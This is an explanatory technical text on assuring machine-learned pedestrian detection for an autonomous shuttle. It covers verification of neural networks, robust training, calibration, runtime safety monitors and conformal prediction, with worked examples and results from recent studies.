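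In the shuttle's fault tree, a detector without a guard may miss at most one person in about 1.4 million encounters. A guard that catches 90% of the people the detector misses relaxes that limit to one in 140,000, and a guard that catches 99% relaxes it to one in 14,000. As with a second detector, these percentages have to hold for the people the first detector misses.

### Guarding or trusting

Guarding works best when a simple component can check safety without interpreting the scene. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is flown by a learned controller and is safe as long as it stays inside a defined block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft nears the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can then take over. Engineers can assure both systems with established methods, however strangely the learned controller behaves.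 The evidence for the guard also stays valid when engineers retrain the controller, because the guard doesn't change. Critical industries have long used similar methods for purchased software of uncertain origin.

Designers can sometimes change the job so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated perception. The town in the example would lose a bus service that runs on its streets, but the team should at least compare the two options before it starts collecting pictures.

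One argument for seeking assurance in the learned component itself is that simple guards are limited. An emergency brake without machine learning can react to an obstacle straight ahead, but accidents vary widely, and a US study used 37 categories to classify 5.9 million of them. The American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking systems, some of which use learned perception, help somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A crude guard also brakes late and hard, and the main system may have to drive oddly to avoid triggering it. Learned perception could recognise a hazard sooner and allow a gentler response.

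Perception is harder to guard than action, so Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems need both approaches. A conventional guard can check a planned action with ordinary physics, for example by calculating whether the shuttle can stop before it reaches a pedestrian, but only if the perception system has detected the pedestrian. The shuttle's team can therefore guard the planner fairly well but still has to find out how good the detector is.

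### Requirements on the data

Requirements on a component should follow from the service the system provides. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, derive them for an unmanned aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A neural network estimates how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. The aircraft has to stay within a set distance of the line, so the important properties of the network are how its errors are distributed and how often they exceed a bound. For the shuttle, reporting a pedestrian 10 cm too far to the left is harmless, but reporting that a pedestrian is on the pavement when they are in the road is a failure.

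The training data then have to cover the operational design domain. Bloomfield and Rushby report that several groups propose a version of conventional assurance in which engineers write requirements, identify hazards, and collect enough data, with sufficient coverage and quality, to address them all. The shuttle's hazard analysis has already identified some of the conditions the data must cover: umbrellas, low sun, parked vans and people lying down. The team also needs data on combinations of conditions, since a thousand pictures of umbrellas at noon may not help much with umbrellas at night.

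Gaps in coverage can reduce accuracy even when the task looks the same. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to recognise German road signs. It classified 96% of German test pictures correctly, but 88% of Belgian ones and about 82% of Chinese ones, even though the test included only types of sign that also occur in Germany.

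The quality of the labels limits what a team can learn from its data. Training sets are so large that another AI system often writes the labels, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not regard such data as high quality. Wrong labels are most dangerous in the test set. Suppose the detector misses ten people in 10,000, and the labelling system misses eight of the same ten. The test will show only two misses, because the other eight people are missing from the labels too. This is a common-cause failure between the detector and the labels used to test it, so people need to check at least the test labels by hand.

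The team also has to keep training and test data apart. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so if the team assigns frames at random, the test set will contain near copies of training frames. Dividing the data by day, place and person is safer. A test set also becomes less reliable when the team uses it repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose the team tests 20 versions of the detector on the same 10,000 encounters, and each has a true miss rate of one person in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, the best version will typically show about five misses instead of ten. A team that picks this version and reports its score will report about half the true miss rate. It needs a final test set that played no part in the choice.

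### Training for robustness

Training for robustness addresses the sensitivity of networks to small changes in the input, which can be too small for a person to notice. It minimizes the loss on the worst nearby version of each picture instead of the picture itself:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } j} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

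Here $\delta$ is a change to the picture that moves no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. Computing the inner maximum exactly is usually too slow. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for a damaging $\delta$ and trains the network on it, but the search may miss a more damaging one. Certified training instead uses a calculated upper bound on the loss, which makes it easier to prove afterwards that the network is robust.

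Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories, trained with a certified training method. With pixel changes of up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, one network classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier could also prove that no permitted change would make the answer wrong. When researchers trained the same design for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

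So protection against larger changes greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. This is an awkward trade-off for the shuttle, which will meet far more ordinary pedestrians than attackers. Robust training is worth trying, but the team should check how many more people it causes the detector to miss in unaltered pictures.

### Confidence, and tests on slices of conditions

A detector usually attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each person it reports. It is calibrated if, at every level $c$,

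$$P(\text{report is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

If the confidence values are calibrated, about 900 of 1,000 reports made with confidence 0.9 should be real people. The planner needs calibrated values to weigh a needless stop against a collision. If it brakes at a calibrated confidence of 0.05, it makes about 19 needless stops for each stop for a real person, and the team can decide whether that is acceptable. If the values are wrong, the team does not know how many needless stops it is accepting. Networks are often overconfident, and engineers can correct much of this by rescaling the scores using data kept out of training.

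Good calibration on average can hide bad calibration in particular conditions. Suppose the detector makes 10,000 reports with confidence 0.9, and 90% are correct, which matches the stated confidence. If 9,000 of the reports were made in daylight and 92% of those were correct, then only 72% of the 1,000 made at night were correct. Calibration also covers only the reports a detector makes, so it doesn't measure how often the detector misses a person.

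The team therefore needs to test the detector on defined slices of the operating conditions and report each result separately. Three kinds of lighting, three kinds of weather, five kinds of person and four kinds of obstruction already make 180 slices. If the team spreads 100,000 test encounters evenly, each slice gets about 556. If the detector misses one person in 100 in a slice, the test will almost certainly show at least one miss. If it misses one in 1,000, there is a 57% chance that the test will show none, and the team could easily mistake the slice for a much safer one. Slice tests are good at finding weak spots, but showing that the whole system meets its target takes far more statistical evidence.

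### Proving a property for every input in a region

Testing checks one input at a time. Formal verification of a neural network seeks a mathematical proof that covers every input in a region, including those nobody has tried. Engineers state an input region $X$ and an output property $\psi$, and software tries to establish that

$$\text{for all } x \in X, \quad \psi(f(x)) \text{ holds}$$

If the property fails, a good verifier returns a counterexample, an input in $X$ that violates it.

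A toy detector shows how this works. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 10. It has two hidden neurons and a score:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - 3h_2 - 3$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, known as a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The detector reports a person if $s$ is positive. In one picture both pixels have brightness 5, so $s = 7$ and the detector reports a person. Would it still report a person after any change of up to 1 in each pixel's brightness?

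Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

1. Both inputs lie between 4 and 6, so $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 8 and 12, and so does $h_1$.
2. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between $-2$ and 2, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 2.
3. The score is at least $8 - 3 \times 2 - 3 = -1$ and at most $12 - 0 - 3 = 9$.

The lower bound is negative, so the calculation neither proves nor disproves the property. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 4$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1 = 6$. Splitting the problem according to the state of the second neuron avoids this impossible combination. If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $s = x_1 + x_2 - 3$, which is at least 5. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $s = 4x_2 - 2x_1 - 3$, which is at least $16 - 12 - 3 = 1$. The score is positive in both cases, which proves the property.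 If the constant were $-5$ instead of $-3$, the input $(6, 4)$ would score $-1$, and the verifier would return it as a counterexample.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains how practical tools combine these steps. An incomplete method computes bounds once and returns either "proved" or "unknown". Better versions carry linear formulas in the inputs through the network instead of bare intervals, as the second case above did. The difference grows quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some inner layers, the final bounds hardly changed in one shallow network but moved by more than 700 in a deeper one. A complete method keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

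Splitting can take a lot of computation because each neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every known complete method can take exponential time in the worst case.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and a prototype of it became the field's standard test. The prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and produces a score for each of five possible turn advisories. Engineers can state useful properties directly in these terms, such as that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead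 and approaching.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, and tested it on this prototype. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains the main idea. Apart from the ReLUs, a network consists of linear equations, which standard algorithms solve easily. Reluplex therefore delays splitting a neuron into two cases for as long as possible, and often avoids it entirely.

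In the original work, a single question took from seconds to days, and some never finished. At the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 standard questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner needed less than three seconds for most of them. In 139 cases the tools proved the property, and in the other 47 they found a counterexample. An engineer can examine each counterexample as a specific encounter between two aircraft.

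### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the competition's main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives some of its results. Where time limits varied or the organisers published only a total, the table shows the average.

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
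| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Classifier for photographs in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is nearly 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the question setters had removed the easy transformer questions. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 that remained. That result is hard to judge because the question setters had also removed most images with known counterexamples, which would have exposed a faulty verifier.

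Verification is becoming feasible for industrial problems of similar size. *Veriphi* (2026) applies it to a network with 105.8 million parameters that plans how Airbus moves transport frames between flights, racks and production lines. The verifier took an average of 2.6 seconds per problem, and for four of the ten problems it proved that the plan was robust to 5% changes in the inputs. Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a network of this size can be analysed in seconds.

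Memory is now a common limit on verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin analysed a network whose main layer held about 4 gigabytes of parameters. Verifying it on one graphics processor required nearly 27 gigabytes of memory. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed.

Verifiers are programs, so they can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample. The winner gave one, and another tool gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Rounding is a subtler problem because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a team that relies on a proof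 should at least repeat it with a second verifier.

### Why a proof about pixels is not a proof about people

Most of the image proofs above establish local robustness, meaning that no small change to one particular picture alters the answer. A detector that never reports anybody would pass this test, since its answer never changes. Bloomfield and Rushby object that robustness is the wrong target because a vehicle needs accurate perception. They also wrote in 2025 that guaranteed robustness had not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car. The 2026 competition came closer with a cut-down version of the YOLO detector, and the winner settled 66 of the 72 questions about it. But the pictures measure only 52 by 52 pixels, and the property is still that a detected object stays detected under small changes.

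The regions are also tiny compared with distances on a road. The winner settled 99 of 100 questions about a camera moving through a room, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. If each proof covered a hundredth of a millimetre either way, the team would need 50,000 proofs for one metre of the shuttle's travel towards one pedestrian, and it would have to start again for the next pedestrian.

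Faster computers would help with the number of proofs, but engineers would still have to supply the property to be proved. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that engineers must define correctness mathematically before they can apply formal methods. They can do this for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For the shuttle, the input region would have to be "all pictures that contain a person in the road", and nobody knows how to specify that in pixels.

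Some researchers try to get around this with a second network that generates pictures. In one set of competition questions, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control other variations, then produces a picture of a road with a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can treat the two as one network with five inputs and check whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The winner settled 20 of the 21 questions, 12 of them with counterexamples. Accuracy of the estimate is a much more useful property to verify than robustness to pixel changes, but a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If it never produces a person under an umbrella, the proof doesn't cover such people, who were also missing from the training data.

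Interpreting single images correctly would still not be enough to make a system safe. Bloomfield and Rushby recount how an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) note that safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they move, so a proof about a model is useful only if engineers can connect it to those requirements.

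For the shuttle, this makes formal verification most useful for the components that use the detector's output. If a small network chose the braking force from distance and speed, the team could state and prove that it always brakes hard enough, provided the distance is right. Zheng and colleagues propose writing such assumptions into a contract between components. The detector's contract would state the conditions in which its reports should be reliable, how well calibrated its confidence must be, and when it must answer "unknown" instead of guessing. The shuttle can meet that last requirement only if something on board can tell, while it is driving, that the conditions no longer hold.

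## Monitoring a learned component while it runs

A network that misses a person usually gives no sign of the error, so designers cannot rely on it to answer "unknown" by itself. A runtime monitor watches a component as it runs and raises an alarm when the component's output is not trustworthy. On the shuttle, the monitor's most important job would be to warn the planner when both detectors wrongly report an empty road.

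Engineers have long monitored conventional machines with simple rules. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Nobody can write such a rule for camera pixels, so monitors for learned perception have to rely on indirect evidence.

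### Three questions

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the threat they address. Each type corresponds to a question about the current situation.

| Question | Type of monitor | A case for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system inside its ODD? | ODD monitor | snow begins to fall |
| Does the input resemble the training data? | out-of-distribution monitor | a person carries an umbrella, which the ODD allows but the training pictures lack |
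| Is this model likely to be wrong here? | out-of-model-scope monitor | the network misses an ordinary pedestrian on a clear day |

A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it gives the right answer. Two networks trained on the same pictures can have different scopes, so each network needs its own out-of-model-scope monitor.

**ODD monitors** mostly use range checks. The shuttle could compare its satellite position with the mapped route, its speed with the 25 km/h limit, and a visibility sensor's reading with the minimum for safe driving. Engineers write these checks themselves and can verify them like other conventional software. The checks cover only conditions that somebody has listed and a sensor can measure.

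**Out-of-distribution monitors** flag inputs that are unlike the data the component was trained on. A simple version calculates properties of each picture, such as brightness, and flags values that were rare in training. This can reveal glare or a faulty camera. But if a detector trained in summer is now used on people in winter coats, the monitor can miss the change, because those pictures may have normal brightness. A more elaborate version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. Autoencoders tend to rebuild unfamiliar pictures badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when the copy differs greatly from the original. Ferreira and colleagues warn that the pictures an autoencoder rebuilds badly may not be the ones on which the detector fails.

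Many monitors look inside the detector instead. Each layer of a network turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features. A distance monitor compares the features of a new picture with those of the training pictures, for example by measuring the distance to the fifth-nearest one. Another common measure is the Mahalanobis distance

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

where $z$ is the new picture's list of features, $\mu$ is the average list in training, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. A deviation counts for more in a feature that seldom varies. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds a distance of 5 in the steady feature but only 0.5 in the variable one.

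Monitoring neuron activation patterns is a coarser version of the same idea. A ReLU neuron is off when its output is zero and on otherwise. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that stores the on-off patterns of the training data and rejects a decision if its pattern is new. The toy detector from the verification example had two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. Suppose every training picture switched on only the first neuron. A picture with pixel brightnesses of 8 and 3 switches on both, so the monitor raises an alarm. The detector's score for that picture is $-7$, so it reports nobody, and the monitor's alarm is the only warning.

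Most researchers call these feature-based methods out-of-distribution detection. Dario and colleagues class them as **out-of-model-scope monitors**, because an unusual feature value may come from the picture or from the way the network processed it. The same class includes monitors that use the network's output, the simplest of which rejects answers with a low confidence score. According to Ferreira and colleagues, such scores show promise for detecting unfamiliar inputs but work less well for detecting errors.

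Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is another warning sign. With Monte Carlo dropout, a designer might estimate the certainty at 90% if 10 of the network's 100 runs deviate from the rest. A moving vehicle may not have enough computing time for these runs.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on a detector that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They trained a small YOLO network on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways, then tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the test pictures, meaning that it missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its outline too inaccurately.

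The ODD monitor checked six numbers describing the aircraft's position and attitude. For instance, the distance to the runway had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the roll angle could not exceed 10 degrees to either side. The out-of-distribution monitor checked each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and number of edges. The out-of-model-scope monitor grouped the feature values that had accompanied correct detections in training, recorded the range of each group, and rejected anything outside those ranges.

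The results below are recalculated as shares of the errors and of all pictures.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Pictures rejected although the detector was right | All pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 15.9% | 20.5% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 40.8% |

The three monitors together caught about half the errors, but they also rejected correct results on 31% of the pictures. They look weaker still when compared with chance, since a monitor that rejected 41% of the pictures at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The ODD and out-of-distribution monitors did barely better than random rejection. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor did clearly better, catching nearly twice as many errors as it would have by rejecting the same number of pictures at random.

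The ODD monitor did poorly at this because the detector made errors on about 22% of the pictures outside the ODD and 20% of those inside it. Rejecting the pictures outside is still reasonable, since the designers never undertook to make the detector work on them. Dario and colleagues kept their out-of-distribution monitor simple to illustrate the principle. They conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

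### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Out-of-distribution monitoring is based on the assumption that a network does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how far this assumption holds by asking how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution monitor would catch. They could simulate such a monitor because they knew which images came from outside the training distribution.

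The experiments covered 54 scenarios, combining two network designs with 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures. Some sets showed objects from classes the network had never learned, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated pictures, and others contained pictures altered by an attack. In most scenarios with unknown classes, the monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made errors on familiar pictures. This happened even though every answer about an unknown class is wrong, which should make the monitor's task easier. With altered pictures, the monitor missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

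Designers must choose how unfamiliar an input has to be before a monitor rejects it. In one example, a network classified 94% of the original pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80%, 55% and 38% as researchers brightened the pictures in three steps. A monitor that rejected every picture at the first step would discard four correct answers for each wrong one. At the third step, most of the answers it discarded would be wrong.

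The 7% figure may also make the perfect monitor look better than it would on a real route, where unfamiliar inputs are probably much rarer than in such tests. As an invented example, suppose a network is wrong on 7% of familiar pictures and on every unfamiliar one. A perfect out-of-distribution monitor catches 93% of the errors if half the pictures are unfamiliar, but only 13% if one picture in a hundred is.

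The runway experiment shows the mismatch from another side. Dario and colleagues corrupted the test pictures in five ways, at three levels of severity. A few of the results show how loosely the out-of-distribution monitor's alarms followed the detector's errors:

| Pictures | Detector wrong | Rejected by the out-of-distribution monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 19% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% |
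| Fog, medium | 26% | 79% |
| Random noise, strong | 82% | 100% |

Fog hardly harmed the detector but set off the monitor on four out of five pictures. Frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's errors, but the monitor raised no more alarms than on the original pictures. The monitor's alarms matched the detector's performance only under strong noise.

Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by whether they reject wrong outputs and accept right ones, regardless of how familiar the input is. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, uses the same standard. By this standard, engineers should also leave out training pictures that the network misclassified when they build a monitor, because treating them as examples of normal operation makes the monitor's boundaries too wide. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training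 pictures. Leaving such pictures out raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

### Predicting missed people

A monitor can also learn from examples of failure. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one to predict whether a detector has missed anybody in a picture. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from pictures without labels. The monitor converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and measures the angle between them:

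$$\text{similarity} = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1 \rVert \, \lVert e_2 \rVert}$$

Training pushes the two lists to point the same way when the detector found everyone and in different directions when it missed someone. Low similarity triggers an alarm. Two random lists of this length are nearly always close to perpendicular, so their similarity is low and a meaningless input should trigger an alarm too.

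The test set contained 2,693 pictures with 10,777 people, of whom the detector found 64.3%. Zimmermann and colleagues set the new monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the pictures it accepted, the detector had found 84.5% of the people, so the share it missed fell by more than half. Three out-of-distribution methods raised the figure only to about 65%. The new monitor ranked a picture with a missed person as riskier than a picture without one 93% of the time, compared with 53 to 54% for those methods and 50% for guessing.

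The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the new monitor learned from labelled failures and the other three did not. But a simpler monitor that also learned from these labels reached only 69.1%, so the labels do not explain the whole gain.

The advantage shrank when the pictures looked different from the training data. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, two of the distance-based methods beat it. Unfamiliarity is better evidence of error when pictures differ drastically from the training data, as sketches do from photographs.

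Running DINO alongside the detector adds a significant delay, which Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured. The monitor also treats a picture as unsafe if the detector misses anyone in it. It does not distinguish between someone at the back of a crowd and someone alone in front of the vehicle, although that is the difference that matters for the shuttle.

### Rules over time

A nearby pedestrian cannot vanish. If the detector reports someone ten metres ahead in one frame and nobody in the next, something is wrong, and a monitor can notice this without interpreting the picture itself. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measurements may change over time. One of their examples is

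$$G\big((\text{distance} < 30 \,\wedge\, \text{pedestrian}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{confidence} > 0.8)\big)$$

$G$ means "always", and $F_{[0,\,0.1]}$ means "at some moment within the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever the detector reports a pedestrian within 30 metres, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. Software can automatically translate the formula into a small monitoring program.

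Yang and Wang tested a related rule in a driving simulator. It required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed without warning in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, the car turned into a low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

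With only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught is about 79% to 99%, so the monitor might miss as many as one failure in five or as few as one in a hundred. Yang and Wang also counted failures by checking the detector against the same property they used to build the monitor, which probably favours the monitor. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, but the upper 95% confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is still 3.6% per run, which would allow about two false alarms an hour if a run lasted one minute.

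In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled this way. A monitor on the road could not apply the rule as written, because it would need independent evidence that the object labelled a statue was a pedestrian.

The shuttle has the same difficulty with the person under the umbrella. A rule about people vanishing works only for those a detector has already found. It would help when glare arrives halfway through an encounter or when the pedestrian disappears behind the parked van, but a person whom both detectors miss throughout would not trigger any rule.

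### Conformal prediction

Most monitors raise an alarm when some score crosses a threshold, and somebody has to choose the threshold. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing it with a statistical guarantee. The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ calibration examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each example a score $s(x, y)$ that is high when the correct answer $y$ fits badly with what the model made of the input $x$.
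3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and let $\hat{q}$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest.
4. For a new input, keep every answer whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

The set $C(X)$ of answers kept in this way contains the correct answer $Y$ with a guaranteed probability, called its coverage:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

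Suppose the shuttle estimates the distance to 99 pedestrians and the engineers measure the true distances. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they take the 90th smallest error. If that is 0.8 metres, the true distance to the next pedestrian will be within 0.8 metres of the estimate with a probability of at least 90%. The engineers don't need to know how the network works to get this guarantee.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If the engineers calibrate on dry days and the shuttle then drives in the rain, the examples are not exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds.

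Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over possible calibration sets and over situations. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage for a single calibration set. With a target of 90%, the true coverage will usually be between about 83% and 95% for a set of 99 examples, and between about 88% and 92% for a set of 999. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out that, for a method that predicts where objects will move, the guarantee does not hold for a specific scene. As with calibration, coverage can be good on average but poor at night.

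Researchers have built alarms on this basis. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a proof of concept that warns test pilots before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot hands over to a backup controller when its planned movement seems likely to spill a bottle. If the robot's trials are exchangeable, the chance of accepting a movement that causes a spill is at most $\alpha$.

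Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extend the method to object detectors. The first step sets the detector's confidence threshold to keep the expected share of missed objects within a budget $\alpha$. The threshold must satisfy

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average share of objects missed in $n$ calibration pictures. The method chooses the highest threshold that passes, since a lower one would let in more false alarms.

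Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested how weather and darkness affect this guarantee. They allowed a detector to miss up to 20% of objects and calibrated its threshold on clear days. At night it missed 28 to 36%. Calibrating separately for night-time conditions brought the miss rate back within the 20% limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. In a second set of pictures, showing fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds kept misses within the limit with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per picture. This approach also requires the vehicle to identify its current conditions, and the camera-based weather estimators they tried could not reliably detect fog.

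The shuttle needs a budget far below 20%, and a smaller budget requires much more data because the term $1/(n+1)$ alone must not exceed $\alpha$. To certify a miss rate of one in 1,000, the team would need at least 999 calibration examples without a single miss. For one in a million, it would need 999,999. Conformal prediction is useful for setting thresholds on individual parts, such as the distance estimate, but certifying a very low failure rate with it takes a lot of data.

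### Adding a monitor to the shuttle

With 5% of their misses shared, the shuttle's two detectors together miss about 51 people per million encounters. In this illustrative example, the team adds a monitor that catches 90% of those misses, independently of what caused them. That leaves 5.1 per million, still about five times the target of one per million. The fleet of 100 shuttles would fail to brake about two or three times a year instead of 25. To reach the target, the monitor would have to catch 98% of the detectors' combined misses. Independence is again a generous assumption, particularly if the monitor was trained on the same pictures as the detectors.

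False alarms are at least as serious a problem. The monitor checks ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would mean 36 false alarms an hour. Researchers often compare monitors at a rate of 5%, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, which would mean 1,800 an hour. The example assumed that each detector raises one false alarm in ten driving hours. To match that rate, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only one picture in 360,000.

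Nearly all the alarms would be false, because real misses are so rare. At one encounter an hour, the detectors jointly miss a person about once in 20,000 driving hours. With 36 false alarms an hour, the monitor would raise nearly 800,000 false alarms for each missed person it caught. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a monitor, because one that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.995% of encounters without catching a single miss.

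The team could require three alarms in a row before the shuttle reacts. If errors on successive pictures were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one in 28,000 hours. The real improvement would be much smaller, because successive pictures are nearly identical and a monitor that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next. Waiting for the third picture also takes 0.2 seconds, during which the shuttle travels 1.4 metres at full speed.

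The number of false alarms the shuttle can tolerate depends partly on how it responds to them, since slowing down a little is less disruptive than an emergency stop. The team should therefore measure the monitor's effect on the whole vehicle. Dario and colleagues' measures are suitable because they cover the dangerous situations that the monitor removes, those that remain, and the safe ones that it interrupts.

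### How the promising directions have fared

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues listed several promising research directions for monitors, including a better way to measure how far new inputs are from the training data, so that monitors could catch many errors with little computing power. Progress on this has been disappointing. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark in which several methods gave unsatisfactory results, although the original papers had reported good ones. In Zimmermann and colleagues' test, the distance-based methods did little better than guessing on familiar kinds of picture. Learning from labelled failures looks like a better direction.

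Cheng and colleagues also wanted monitors that people can understand, with rules such as "no object in the picture can be impossibly large". Yang and Wang's results support this approach, although they come from one simulator and one detector. When their monitor missed two failures, they could see which rule it lacked, which they could not have learned from a threshold on the distance between two lists of features.

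Detecting "unknown unknowns", hazards that nobody has thought of, remains the hardest of these goals. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor still ranked cartoons, paintings and other unfamiliar kinds of picture correctly 80% of the time, compared with 69% for the best distance-based method. This is real progress in ranking, but the detector found only about a third of the people even in the pictures that the monitor accepted.

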